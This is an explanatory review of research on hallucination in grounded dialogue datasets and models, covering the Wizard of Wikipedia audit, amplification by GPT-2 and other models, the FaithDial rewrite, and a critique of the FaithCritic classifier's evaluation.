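| Generic | "Are you a fan of hard rock?" |
| Uncooperative | A Seeker who can't find a job asks what the Wizard does, and the Wizard explains the purpose of marketing |

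The rules are strict enough to count part of the reply about love as unsupported, even though that part only agrees with what the Seeker has just said. A bare "I'm not sure about that" counts as generic, so admitting ignorance gets no credit unless the Wizard also adds something from the source, as the Wizard does in the reply about dragons.

The annotators also labelled speech acts, using a taxonomy that William Stiles published in 1992. Besides disclosure and edification, it has advisement (suggestions, commands and permission), confirmation (agreement, disagreement and shared experience), questions, and acknowledgement, which only signals that the speaker has heard ("Mmm. OK"). One reply can contain several speech acts, and they don't determine whether it is faithful. For example, the reply about dragons is a disclosure, because the Wizard expresses uncertainty, but the source still supports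 it.

### Who judged the replies

The main judges were two students with a background in linguistics. They trained by discussing cases with the researchers and justified in writing their labels for 50 replies. They then labelled 200 randomly chosen replies from each dataset's training data. For Wizard of Wikipedia, Dziri and colleagues had already removed the turns in which the Wizard did not click a sentence.

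The students agreed closely, as measured by Fleiss' kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was between 0.83 and 0.89 for the five labels and between 0.72 and 0.78 for the speech acts.

Four crowdworkers then labelled another 4,000 replies, all from Wizard of Wikipedia because its short snippets make the work faster. They had passed a 14-question test and a pilot round with individual feedback, and earned about $18 to $20 an hour. For each reply, they answered a series of questions, starting with whether it contained any facts, opinions or feelings that the source did not support. When three workers labelled the same 500 replies, their agreement (kappa) was 0.75 for the five labels and 0.61 for the speech acts.

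### Most human replies go beyond their source

The two students found unsupported content in 62.0% of the replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.5% of those from CMU-DoG and 63.9% of those from Topical-Chat. Disclosure was the largest type of hallucination in every dataset, at 50.9%, 56.2% and 61.5% respectively. Unsupported facts were also common, and many replies contained both. Later in the surfing conversation, for example, the Wizard mentions a hidden cove nearby with great waves, then adds that waves suitable for surfing are found mainly in the Pacific, where the snippet has only "the ocean".

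The crowdworkers' figure for Wizard of Wikipedia was higher, at 74.4%. The 95% margin of error for a sample of 200 is about 7 points, so the 12-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The crowdworkers were probably stricter, perhaps because they were first asked to look for unsupported content. When Dziri and colleagues had workers check Wizard of Wikipedia again for FaithDial, the rate was 71.4%. Most replies contained unsupported content in all three checks, though the exact rate varied with who judged them.

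The figures for the other two datasets are less reliable, because the annotators probably saw only part of what the workers had read. Topical-Chat sources averaged 300 words in the audit, but about three quarters of its conversations came with a newspaper article, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues chose articles of 600 to 1,000 words. A fact that a worker took from a part the annotators didn't see would look made up.

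CMU-DoG has the same problem with its sections. In one of the printed examples of a hallucinated reply, the worker says that *The Social Network* "even has Justin Timberlake in it". The source printed beside it is a plot summary that doesn't name any actors, but the first section of each film document lists the cast, so the worker may well have read Timberlake's name there. The worker also says in this reply that they have never seen Timberlake act, which no document could support, so the reply would count as at least a partial hallucination anyway.

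### What the instructions can explain

CMU-DoG was the only dataset that banned personal knowledge, yet it has the highest overall rate. The overall rates are within five points of each other, though, which is well within the margin of error.

The ban may still have reduced the use of outside facts. More than half of CMU-DoG's hallucinations were disclosures, which Zhou and colleagues had encouraged by asking for opinions. The ban also didn't apply to workers without a document, and the audit's description of the data doesn't make clear whether their messages were excluded. If they were included, some of the 66.5% comes from workers who had no document to draw on.

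The mix of labels differs across the datasets much more than the totals do. The share of replies that use the source at all, counting both supported replies and partial hallucinations, is 75% for Wizard of Wikipedia, 41% for Topical-Chat and 25% for CMU-DoG. Wizards had to pick out one sentence immediately before typing, which seems to have been effective in getting them to use the source, though they still added things of their own. Part of the gap must also come from the missing text in the other two datasets.

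So the instructions alone explain rather little here. Measuring their effect would require giving the same documents to two randomly chosen groups of workers and changing only the instructions, which none of the three projects did.

### Three models compared with the human replies

Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-2, the BART-based DoHA, and CTRL on each dataset. CTRL is GPT-2 with the control tokens for faithful replies. Its inventors had not released their code, so Dziri and colleagues discussed the model with them several times before rebuilding it.

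The same two students labelled 200 replies per model and dataset. All figures are percentages except the ROUGE-L overlap with the source. The generic column gives the percentage remaining after the other labels.

| Written by | Full hallucination | Partial | All hallucination | Supported and cooperative | Supported but uncooperative | Generic | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wizard of Wikipedia** | | | | | | | |
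| Humans | 19.7 | 42.3 | 62.0 | 24.1 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 36.1 |
| GPT-2 | 66.0 | 15.2 | 81.2 | 11.7 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 27.0 |
| DoHA | 39.6 | 28.9 | 68.5 | 12.7 | 7.1 | 11.7 | 30.6 |
| CTRL | 31.0 | 5.0 | 36.0 | 19.5 | 42.0 | 2.5 | 51.3 |
| **CMU-DoG** | | | | | | | |
| Humans | 61.4 | 5.1 | 66.5 | 16.2 | 4.1 | 13.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-2 | 75.5 | 6.0 | 81.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| DoHA | 62.5 | 10.0 | 72.5 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 5.1 |
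| CTRL | 62.5 | 4.5 | 67.0 | 13.5 | 17.0 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| **Topical-Chat** | | | | | | | |
| Humans | 46.8 | 17.1 | 63.9 | 22.9 | 0.5 | 12.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-2 | 70.5 | 8.5 | 79.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| DoHA | 53.0 | 25.0 | 78.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| CTRL | 48.5 | 16.7 | 65.2 | 12.1 | 20.7 | 2.0 | 7.9 |

Dziri and colleagues conclude that models amplify hallucination, meaning that hallucinations are more frequent in the models' responses than in their training data. They mistakenly write that GPT-2 amplifies "full hallucination by 19.2%" on Wizard of Wikipedia, but 19.2 percentage points is the rise in all hallucination, from 62.0% to 81.2%. Full hallucination rose by 46.3 points, from 19.7% to 66.0%.

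Three quarters of the human replies used the source snippet in some way, compared with about 31% of GPT-2's. In one example, the snippet was a definition of cinematography. Asked what it thought of cinematography, GPT-2 made no use of the snippet and replied that it was studying the subject and had been doing photography for over 15 years.

CTRL was the exception on Wizard of Wikipedia, with a hallucination rate of only 36.0%. But 42.0% of its replies were uncooperative, and most of these copied large parts or all of the source without adapting them to the conversation. CTRL's replies were both supported by the source and suited to the conversation 19.5% of the time, compared with 24.1% for the humans.

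Even that may overstate how well CTRL does. In the paper's example, its reply to the question about cinematography begins "You're right", recites the entire definition, and ends "What about you?" Dziri and colleagues present this as an example of entailment rather than of an uncooperative reply.

A similar trade-off appears in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026), which describes training models to cite numbered passages. One of them, LLaMA-3.2-1B, did not cite the passages but reached a hallucination rate of zero by staying noncommittal and avoiding specific claims.

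On the other two datasets, CTRL hallucinated about as often as the humans did, possibly because its control tokens depend on an NLI model and on word overlap, and such automatic measures tend to do worse on longer sources. Those datasets also contain fewer supported replies to learn from.

### How strong is the evidence for amplification?

These are the changes in overall hallucination relative to the human replies, in percentage points:

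| | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | +19.2 | +6.5 | −26.0 |
| CMU-DoG | +15.0 | +6.0 | +0.5 |
| Topical-Chat | +15.1 | +14.1 | +1.3 |

With 200 replies on each side of a comparison, the 95% margin of error for a difference is about 9 points. GPT-2's three increases and DoHA's increase on Topical-Chat are clearly larger than that. DoHA's other two increases could be due to chance. Dziri and colleagues write that even models designed to reduce hallucination amplify it, but for CTRL the only evidence is increases of 0.5 and 1.3 points on CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat.

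The comparison also uses human replies from the training data and model replies from the test data. The same protocol produced both sets, so the human rates are probably similar in each. Still, labeling human and model replies to the same messages would have been better, because a hard batch of messages would then have affected both equally.

The size of the effect also depends on whose judgments are used as the baseline. If the crowdworkers' 74.4% were the baseline, GPT-2's increase on Wizard of Wikipedia would be 7 points instead of 19. The students' figure is the fairer baseline because they also judged the models.

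Other results suggest that amplification depends on the model. In the FaithDial team's comparison, T5's hallucination rate was 55.8%, lower than all three estimates for the human replies. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators had also rated T5 above the human Wizards. GPT-2 seems to have amplified hallucination in this experiment, but the evidence doesn't establish that training on these datasets generally causes amplification.

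### Possible causes of amplification

Dziri and colleagues suggest four causes: exposure bias, maximum-likelihood training, sampling, and habits learned from internet text. They acknowledge that they tested none of these. Other researchers have tested some of them, before or since, mostly on other tasks.

**Exposure bias** is a mismatch between training, where a model predicts each word from the previous words a human wrote, and use, where it predicts from the words it has generated. An early mistake can therefore lead to more. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) found that a training method that reduces this mismatch cut the rate of hallucinated translations on unfamiliar kinds of text, where it had been 33–35%. On familiar kinds, the rate was already low, at 1–2%. In *Thinking Hallucination for Video Captioning* (2022),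 two methods meant to reduce exposure bias barely changed a hallucination score, from 7.02 to 7.01 and 6.98. The audit tested each model on the same kind of conversation it had trained on, so exposure bias probably wasn't the main cause of the models' hallucinations.

Training with the ordinary maximum-likelihood loss is a good explanation for why models reproduce the hallucinations in their data. It doesn't by itself explain why they amplify them, because a model that matched the data perfectly would hallucinate in 62% of its replies, not 81%.

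**Sampling** has the most direct evidence. Dziri and colleagues conjecture that the model often gives the correct reply the highest probability, and that drawing words at random leads it away from that reply. *Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021) and *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, published by another group in 2023, both report human judgements of replies from GPT-2 trained on OpenDialKG, a set of conversations whose sources are facts from a knowledge graph. The 2023 figures cover only content from outside the source.

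| How the model chooses words | Hallucinated, 2021 | Hallucinated, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest word (greedy) | 21.3% | 18.8% |
| Beam search | 25.7% | 17.1% |
| Random, from the top 50% of probability | 33.0% | 27.3% |
| Random, from the top 90% of probability | 31.7% | 26.6% |
| Random, from the 20 likeliest words | 40.3% | – |

At the 50% setting, the closest to the audit's 60%, random choice raised hallucination by about 8 to 12 points over greedy choice. A similar effect in the audit would account for much of GPT-2's increase. Shuster and colleagues saw a similar effect with BART on Wizard of Wikipedia, where restricted random sampling gave about the same overlap with the human reply as beam search but noticeably lower Knowledge F1.

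However, random choice doesn't have to increase hallucination. Suppose that 62% of the probability at the start of a reply belongs to openings that lead to unsupported content, and 38% to openings that lead to supported content. Drawing from all of them would give a hallucination rate of 62%. The audit's setting keeps only the likeliest options that together reach 60%, and the effect of this depends on how the probability is spread:

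- If a single opening such as "I love" has the whole 62%, the model keeps only that one and hallucinates every time.
- If there are 31 unsupported openings with 2% each and one supported opening with 38%, the model keeps the supported one and eleven of the others. The hallucination rate is then $0.22/0.60 = 37\%$.

Invented names, the typical error on OpenDialKG, are like the second case because there are many wrong names and few right ones. Stock expressions of enthusiasm, such as saying how much one loves something, are more like the first case. Greedy decoding could make them more common, so the results on OpenDialKG may not carry over to a model that often produces them.

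In the first case, a common pattern crowds out a rarer one, and this could also happen during training. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, show mathematically how standard training can favour the majority's features and neglect those of a minority. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), image classifiers amplified a bias mainly when the biased feature was easier to recognise than the correct one. Neither study looked at dialogue, but the second finding resembles Dziri and colleagues' suggestion that hallucination is easier to learn than entailment. A model can learn to write "I love that too!" without reading the snippet.

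**Pretraining** is the vaguest of the four. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false statements to the statistics of pretraining and to tests that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. This explains wrong dates and names recalled from memory well, but it is less helpful for explaining why a model given the right snippet ignores it and describes a photography career it never had.

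Later work on fine-tuning suggests a fifth explanation. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), earlier experiments showed that training on examples that can be answered without the supplied text makes a model rely more on its own memory. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that few examples in three common training sets depend on the supplied text, and argues that models therefore learn to give the user's text less weight. Grounded conversations in which most replies go beyond the source could have a similar effect. That would fit the steep drop in GPT-2's use of the snippet, but a drop on Wizard of Wikipedia would be surprising, because its human replies use the source most.

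Unfamiliar facts in the human replies could also harm models trained on them. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), after a model was trained on facts it did not already know, its accuracy fell by more than half on questions of the same type and also fell on unrelated questions. Clean data might not prevent hallucination, since the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites evidence that models hallucinate even when the training texts hardly diverge from their sources.

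### Should opinions count as hallucinations?

In a chat about the film *Mean Girls*, the Seeker praised one of the actors, and GPT-2 replied, "Mean Girls was a classic." Dziri and colleagues list the reply as a hallucination, though many people would call it an ordinary remark about a film.

The main objection to the audit is that opinions and small talk are a normal part of conversation, so counting them as hallucinations inflates the rates. Kamei, Shiono and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment*, noting that Wizards had instructions to be engaging and that people tolerate more looseness in such remarks than in factual statements. They propose first removing the sentences that need no fact-check, then testing only the rest for hallucination. *TRUE* had similarly kept only factual replies, not personal ones, in one of its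 dialogue datasets.

To build a detector for such sentences, Kamei and colleagues split Wizard replies from the FaithDial data into sentences and had three crowdworkers classify each one. The resulting dataset, DDFC, contains 1,317 sentences:

| Type of sentence | Number | Share | Needs a fact-check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, feedback and similar | 141 | 10.7% | No |
| Suggestions, advice and similar | 110 | 8.4% | No |
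| Opinions, feelings and personal experience | 540 | 41.0% | No |
| Objective information | 526 | 39.9% | Yes |

By this standard, about 60% of the sentences need no check. All three workers agreed on 60.0% of the sentences they saw, and two of the three agreed on another 36.9%. Kamei and colleagues dropped the remaining 3.1%.

Kamei and colleagues then trained classifiers on 1,000 sentences and tested them on the other 317. The best, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, was right 88.33% of the time. GPT-4, which had no training on the task, scored 57.73%. The published recall figures imply that 184 of the test sentences needed no check, so GPT-4 did no better than answering "no check needed" every time, which would have scored 58.0%. Its score is weak evidence of how well the models of 2026 would do. The researchers left it to future work to test whether the filter leads to replies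 that are both factual and engaging.

The audit's speech-act labels allow a rough estimate of how much this objection matters. If disclosure makes up the same share of full and partial hallucinations, not counting disclosures as hallucinations would lower the hallucination rate from 62.0% to about 30% on Wizard of Wikipedia, from 66.5% to 29% on CMU-DoG, and from 63.9% to 25% on Topical-Chat. It would probably also reduce the amplification, because GPT-2 and DoHA mainly amplified disclosure. A quarter or more of the human replies would still go beyond the source in some other way.

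Not all disclosures should be excused, though, because personal remarks often contain factual claims. The surfing Wizard's remark about a cove included a false claim about the Pacific. One DDFC sentence says that the speaker's low back pain usually improves within a few weeks of taking it easy. The workers labelled this as personal experience that needs no check, and Kamei and colleagues count their classifier as wrong for marking it for checking. But if a chatbot said this to someone with back pain, it would serve as medical advice, so the classifier's label seems better.

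In the FaithDial paper, Dziri and colleagues argue that the Wizard should rely only on the source because it stands in for a bot, while the Seeker is a human who may chat about anything. They also argue that a human Wizard who takes on a fictitious persona teaches the model to do the same. They accept opinions that the source supports. For example, a Wizard whose source quotes glowing reviews could say that a film is well liked.

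The argument is strongest for claims that no machine could truthfully make, such as having surfed. In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) measured how common such claims are. They showed crowdworkers pairs of messages from nine sources and asked whether a machine could truthfully give the second message as a reply to the first. About 14% of the Wizard's turns in Wizard of Wikipedia failed this test, compared with about 30% in a dataset of pure chit-chat.

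By the same rough calculation as before, disclosures that the source doesn't support make up about 32% of the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia. Having a machine as the speaker would therefore rule out fewer than half of these disclosures. This estimate is approximate because Gros and colleagues used about 100 turns per source, and their raters were often vague about their reasons. Some raters were also asked to imagine a futuristic humanoid robot, which can truthfully say more than a chatbot can. Still, many raters apparently accepted a machine that expresses a taste in films.

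The two sides are partly answering different questions. The strict count is the right one for checking whether a reply stays within its source and for deciding what a model should learn to imitate. But the 62% it produces is a poor guide to how often people or models say something false. Reporting disclosures separately, as the audit does, seems better than excusing them or counting them together with invented facts.

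Gros and colleagues also had a practical suggestion for future datasets, which was to tell the human Wizards that they are playing a machine.

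## FaithDial: rewriting the data, 2022

Dziri and colleagues made FaithDial by paying crowdworkers to rewrite part of Wizard of Wikipedia so that the Wizard became a bot that relies only on its snippet. They then trained the same models on the old and the new data and compared how often each version hallucinated.

In one conversation, a Seeker asks whether the Wizard has ever had a broken heart. The original Wizard says he had one last year, after breaking up with a girlfriend, and that it was terrible. The rewritten Wizard says no, because "I'm a machine and I can't feel pain", but adds that a broken heart is intense emotionally and physically. The rewrite drops the "sometimes" from the snippet's "sometimes physical", so a strict judge could object even to this showcase example.

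### Why edit old conversations

Rashkin and colleagues had kept the old data partly because collecting new conversations under stricter rules looked expensive. Editing the old conversations was a cheaper way to get cleaner data. Dziri and colleagues argued that the old data still contained useful faithful material and that correcting a reply is faster than writing one. Editing would also give them a hallucinated and a faithful version of the same turn to use in training.

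The FaithDial paper doesn't report how long writing from scratch would have taken, and a similar comparison found that editing was no faster. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) had annotators write sentences for NLI data either from scratch or by editing an existing sentence. Both took three to four minutes per prompt. But FaithDial's editors were also given the Seeker's messages and a chosen snippet, and they didn't need a partner online at the same time, so editing probably did save money.

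Wizard of Wikipedia suited this plan because the audit had found far fewer complete hallucinations in it than in CMU-DoG or Topical-Chat. Editors can repair a partial hallucination but have to discard a complete one. Dziri and colleagues kept only conversations that had a snippet and that the Seeker had started. They used all of these from the validation and test sets, but only 44% of those from the training set because their budget was limited.

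### The editing rules

For each Wizard reply, a worker went through these steps:

1. Decide whether the reply contains any facts, opinions or feelings that the snippet does not support. If it does, say what kind they are and whether the Seeker's message prompted them. Then rewrite the reply using only facts from the snippet.
2. If nothing is unsupported, check that the reply conveys something from the snippet. If it doesn't, it is generic, and the worker adds supported content.
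3. If the reply is faithful, decide whether it is cooperative. A reply that ignores the Seeker's question needs a rewrite that fits the conversation and stays within the snippet. A cooperative reply can stay as it is.

Workers had to paraphrase the snippet, and software checked that they did not copy segments of it. Otherwise, pasting in the snippet would have been the easiest way to repair a reply.

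When the snippet didn't answer the Seeker's question, the new Wizard had to admit this and then share what the snippet did offer. In one rewritten response, the Wizard has no rap artists to recommend but does "have some history", and then discusses the West African griots who preceded rap.

Such fallback replies are common. A linguist read 45 of the conversations and found that 48% contained questions or remarks that the snippet could not answer. In those conversations, an average of about a third of the Wizard's replies had become fallbacks, which would make roughly 16% of all Wizard replies. Half of the fallbacks responded to objective questions about the topic, 30% to personal questions and 20% to opinions.

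Some of those objective questions probably had answers in other sentences that the original Wizard could see, but the editor had to answer from the one sentence the Wizard had selected. So FaithDial contains admissions of ignorance that a bot with the whole article would not need to make.

When a new reply left the Seeker's next message out of place, workers edited that message too. In the surfing conversation, the Seeker originally answered the Wizard's question about sharks. In the edited version, the Seeker asks whether there are any waves outside the ocean. The Wizard's next snippet explains that lakes and rivers can have waves suitable for surfing. The editor seems to have written the question to fit the answer, which real users don't do. We can't tell from one example how common this was, but workers edited 28.1% of the Seeker's messages.

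### Ten workers and a daily check

The workers lived in the United States or Canada and had to answer 20 test questions correctly. They then did a pilot round of about 60 tasks. Dziri and colleagues emailed examples of how to fix mistakes to the workers who made them, and removed those whose work was poor. During the main round, a linguistics student reviewed about ten tasks per worker every day, rejected bad edits and blocked workers who kept repeating mistakes. Ten workers remained at the end. They earned about $17 to $18 an hour.

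The finished dataset has 5,649 conversations and 50,761 utterances. Workers edited 21,447 of the Wizard's replies (84.7%). Only 79.1% were hallucinated, generic or uncooperative, so workers must also have changed some acceptable replies, perhaps to fit an earlier edit.

Agreement on edits is hard to measure because two good rewrites can have few words in common. Dziri and colleagues instead measured agreement on the labels, and argued that a worker who labels replies reliably will usually edit them well too. As a more direct check, they had three new workers judge 500 edited replies, and 94.4% were judged faithful by majority vote.

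Dziri and colleagues compare this with 20.9% for the original replies. But 7.7% of the original replies were generic or uncooperative, and the new check had no separate category for these, so it is fairer to compare the hallucination rates, which fell from 71.4% to 5.6%.

The new replies are also less like an encyclopedia than the faithful replies in the original data, 98.9% of which just stated information. In FaithDial, 78.3% of the faithful replies contain objective information, often mixed with questions, acknowledgements, or opinions that the snippet supports, while 13.0% are purely disclosures and 8.6% purely questions. Coverage is similar in the two datasets, but density is always low in FaithDial and often high in the original, so the editors reused the snippet's words without copying long stretches.

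### A critic trained on both versions

Dziri and colleagues also used the edits to train a critic, a classifier that labels a reply as faithful or hallucinated given its source. Its training set, FaithCritic, has about 34,000 examples. The 14,000 hallucinated ones are original Wizard replies, and the 20,000 faithful ones are the rewritten replies plus the original replies that workers judged faithful.

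They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on this set and compared it with versions trained on the NLI datasets MNLI and DNLI and on DECODE, a set of contradictions within conversations. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Test data | Critic trained on FaithCritic | Trained on MNLI | Trained on DNLI | Trained on DECODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | 71.6 | 61.1 | 59.8 | 58.8 |
| FaithCritic | 86.5 | 81.6 | 30.9 | 38.5 |
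| MNLI | 74.7 | 93.1 | 52.4 | 62.5 |

The FaithCritic model did best on BEGIN without having trained on it. The 12.8-point gain reported in the paper's abstract is its margin over DECODE, the weakest of the three, and its margin over MNLI is 10.5 points. FaithCritic's score of 71.6% is not obviously good, because 70.1% of the replies in BEGIN's final version are unattributable. If the test had the same proportions, a critic that called everything hallucinated would have done nearly as well. FaithCritic also did well in Kulkarni and colleagues' later test on BEGIN's Wizard of Wikipedia replies, which is better evidence of its quality.

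A more serious problem is that every hallucinated example is an original reply, while most faithful examples are rewrites. The rewrites have a recognisable style, in which the Wizard is a bot and often begins a fact with "did you know". A classifier could therefore do well by recognising this style, without reading the source.

If workers edited the training conversations at the same rate as the rest, about 15,600 of the 20,000 faithful examples are rewrites. A classifier that labeled every rewrite faithful and every original reply hallucinated would be right about those 15,600 and all 14,000 hallucinated examples, or roughly 87% of the total. The actual critic scored 86.5% on its test data.

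The match may be a coincidence. The model trained on MNLI had no training examples in the editors' style and still reached 81.6%, so checking entailment is enough to classify most of this data correctly. The FaithCritic model's 74.7% on MNLI also suggests that it learned something about entailment. But its accuracy on FaithCritic doesn't show how much it relies on entailment and how much on recognizing the editors' style.

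Editing doesn't always create this problem. When Bowman and colleagues had annotators edit existing text for all three NLI labels, words that often reveal the label became less common. In FaithCritic, by contrast, workers had rewritten examples of only one label.

### Training a model to prefer faithful replies

Dziri and colleagues also used the pairs of old and new replies to train dialogue models. They added a second loss, InfoNCE, to the usual training on gold replies. InfoNCE is a contrastive loss, which means that it trains a model to tell a good example from bad ones:

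$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{\mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{x}^+}}{e^{\mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{x}^+} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{\mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{x}_i^-}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{c}$ is a vector representing the conversation and the snippet, $\mathbf{x}^+$ is the vector for the faithful reply, and $\mathbf{x}_1^-, \dots, \mathbf{x}_k^-$ are the vectors for up to eight hallucinated replies. The product $\mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ is large when a reply's vector points in a similar direction to $\mathbf{c}$. The loss therefore falls as the product for the faithful reply grows relative to the products for the hallucinated ones.

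If the faithful reply and eight hallucinated replies all have equal products, the fraction is 1/9 and the loss is 2.20. If the faithful reply's product is 3 higher than each of the others, the fraction is $e^3/(e^3+8) = 0.72$ and the loss is 0.34. A lead of 5 lowers the loss to 0.05, which leaves little room for further improvement.

Some of the hallucinated replies were original Wizard replies that workers had labelled as hallucinated. For the rest, a program changed a verb or a name in the snippet, and a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia wrote a reply from the altered version. For example, if a snippet links the colour green with merchants in the Middle Ages and the program replaces "merchants" with "sailors", the model might write a fluent reply about sailors, which is a hallucination relative to the original snippet. These examples are useful because they sound right and stay on topic.

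### What happened to the models

Dziri and colleagues tested all the models on FaithDial's test conversations. The critic graded every reply. For eight versions of T5, three people also judged 200 replies each, following the two stages of AIS. They rated the faithful replies for cooperativeness and engagingness on a scale of 1 to 4.

| Version of T5 | Hallucinated (critic) | Hallucinated (human) | Cooperative | Engaging |
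|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on Wizard of Wikipedia** | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 46.5% | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.72 |
| Control tokens | 45.2% | 44.2% | 1.97 | 1.33 |
| Loss truncation | 41.4% | 42.5% | 2.87 | 1.83 |
| **Trained on FaithDial** | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 4.3% | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.33 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia first, then FaithDial | 2.0% | 20.9% | 3.59 | 2.37 |
| Control tokens | 5.7% | 20.8% | 2.55 | 2.10 |
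| Loss truncation | 4.0% | 24.2% | 3.59 | 2.03 |
| InfoNCE | 1.4% | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.60 |

Changing the data helped much more than changing the method. Ordinary T5 trained on FaithDial hallucinated less than any version trained on the old data, although FaithDial is about a third as large. In human ratings, its hallucination rate fell by 32.6 points, with a margin of error of about 9.

The human ratings don't show that any of the methods helped once the data was clean. Dziri and colleagues mark InfoNCE's 19.9% as significantly better than the other four results. But its gap to control tokens, at 20.8%, is about two replies out of 200, and even the gap to loss truncation is within the margin of error. InfoNCE may have made the faithful replies better, since it had the highest ratings for cooperativeness and engagingness.

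### Why the critic and the humans disagree

The critic's results roughly match the human judges' for models trained on the old data, but it flags far fewer hallucinations than they do for models trained on FaithDial. It flagged 4.3% of ordinary T5's replies, while the humans rejected 23.2%. Even if every reply it flagged was a real hallucination, it missed about four in five hallucinations for T5 and more than nine in ten for InfoNCE.

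This is what one would expect if the critic responds partly to style. A model trained on FaithDial learns to write like the editors, and the critic learned to classify text written that way as faithful. The InfoNCE model has a further advantage because it learned to move away from original Wizard replies that workers had labelled as hallucinated, and the critic's only training examples of hallucination were replies of this kind.

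The remaining errors may also be of a kind the critic never learned to catch. In many of its hallucinated examples, a Wizard describes personal experiences such as surfing or heartbreak, which are easier to spot than one misstated detail from a bot's snippet. The critic was also trained to accept the 5.6% of edited replies that still contained hallucinations, because its training set counted them as faithful.

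Overly strict human judging is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Judges might have rejected remarks like "I'm a bot" because no snippet says so, but the gold replies contain the same kind of remark, and human judges rejected only 5.6% of those replies. The critic is lenient on the gold replies too, flagging 0.4% of them when Ghaddar and colleagues later ran it.

Results on the original test conversations of three datasets show errors in both directions. These compare T5 trained on each dataset's own data with T5 trained on FaithDial:

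| Test conversations | Trained on | Hallucinated (critic) | Hallucinated (human) | Cooperative | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Its own data | 57.9% | 48.0% | 2.96 | 1.39 |
| | FaithDial | 7.7% | 24.2% | 3.54 | 2.78 |
| CMU-DoG | Its own data | 95.5% | 68.4% | 3.43 | 1.57 |
| | FaithDial | 21.8% | 48.4% | 3.29 | 2.14 |
| Topical-Chat | Its own data | 95.0% | 71.4% | 3.53 | 2.56 |
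| | FaithDial | 59.3% | 41.0% | 3.07 | 2.20 |

The critic flagged more responses as hallucinated than the humans did for all three models trained on the old data. On Wizard of Wikipedia and CMU-DoG, it also flagged fewer than the humans did for the model trained on FaithDial, so both errors exaggerated the benefit of the new data. On CMU-DoG, hallucination fell by 74 points according to the critic and by 20 according to the humans. On Topical-Chat, the critic flagged too many responses from both models, perhaps because the sources are long, and its estimate of the improvement was close to the human one.

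The critic can still be useful for grading models unrelated to FaithDial. But when researchers use it to measure the benefit of training on FaithDial, the critic has learned from the same replies as the model it is grading, so the human ratings are better evidence. Dziri concluded in her doctoral thesis, *Towards Building Coherent and Faithful Conversational Models* (2023), that no evaluation should rely on a single metric. Some later users of the dataset have replaced the critic. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026), for example, uses a Claude model to judge FaithDial replies.

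Q², which was not trained on FaithDial, showed a much smaller improvement. T5's score rose from 75.2 to 79.5 in the version that compares answers with an NLI model. Dziri and colleagues suggest that Q² handles partial hallucinations poorly. Another likely reason is that it discards questions about "I" and "my". If the new data mainly stopped T5 from inventing a personal life, Q² would miss most of the change.

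### Engagement and unanswerable questions

The higher engagement ratings, which seem to show that a faithful bot need not be dull, cover only replies that the judges had already found faithful. A lively but unsupported answer like "I absolutely love to surf" never received an engagement score. The ratings therefore compare only the models' faithful replies, and can't show which model people would rather talk to. Dinan and colleagues' live conversations came closer to measuring that, but FaithDial did not repeat them.

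One average also falls below the scale's stated minimum of 1. The judges rated abstractiveness in the same way, and T5 with control tokens, trained on the old data, averaged 0.92.

Dziri and colleagues also tested models on 200 questions that the snippet could not answer, with three people judging whether each reply was appropriate. T5 trained on FaithDial with InfoNCE gave appropriate replies to 83.2% of the questions, compared with 33.3% for T5 trained on the old data with loss truncation. In one printed example, both models were asked whether they had considered being a paramedic. The model trained on the old data said it was a nurse and found the hospital tiring. The FaithDial model said it was a bot and so couldn't be a paramedic, then described the job using its snippet.

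The two models differ in both data and training method, so the large gap between them can't be attributed to the data alone, though the data is the likelier cause. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question could also do very well on this test. Ruling that out would require testing the same model on questions whose answers are in the snippet and counting its unnecessary refusals.

On the other datasets, training on FaithDial made responses more faithful but sometimes worse in other ways. On Topical-Chat, the model trained on FaithDial was less cooperative and less engaging than the one trained on Topical-Chat. In one of the printed examples, the partner mentions the University of Iowa's pink locker room and wonders why it is pink. The FaithDial model can't say why, calls the fact interesting, and changes the subject to the highest score in football. This response counts as faithful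 but barely addresses the question. On CMU-DoG, cooperativeness fell slightly. Dziri and colleagues write that engagingness fell there too, but their figures show a rise from 1.57 to 2.14.

### Did the data cause the hallucinations?

The 2022 audit could only compare models with their training data. FaithDial comes closer to an experiment, because the same model learned from two versions of similar conversations. T5 hallucinated far less after training on the new version. The improvement also appeared on the original Wizard of Wikipedia test, where nobody had rewritten the Seeker's messages to suit the snippets. This is strong evidence that the original training data caused much of the hallucination.

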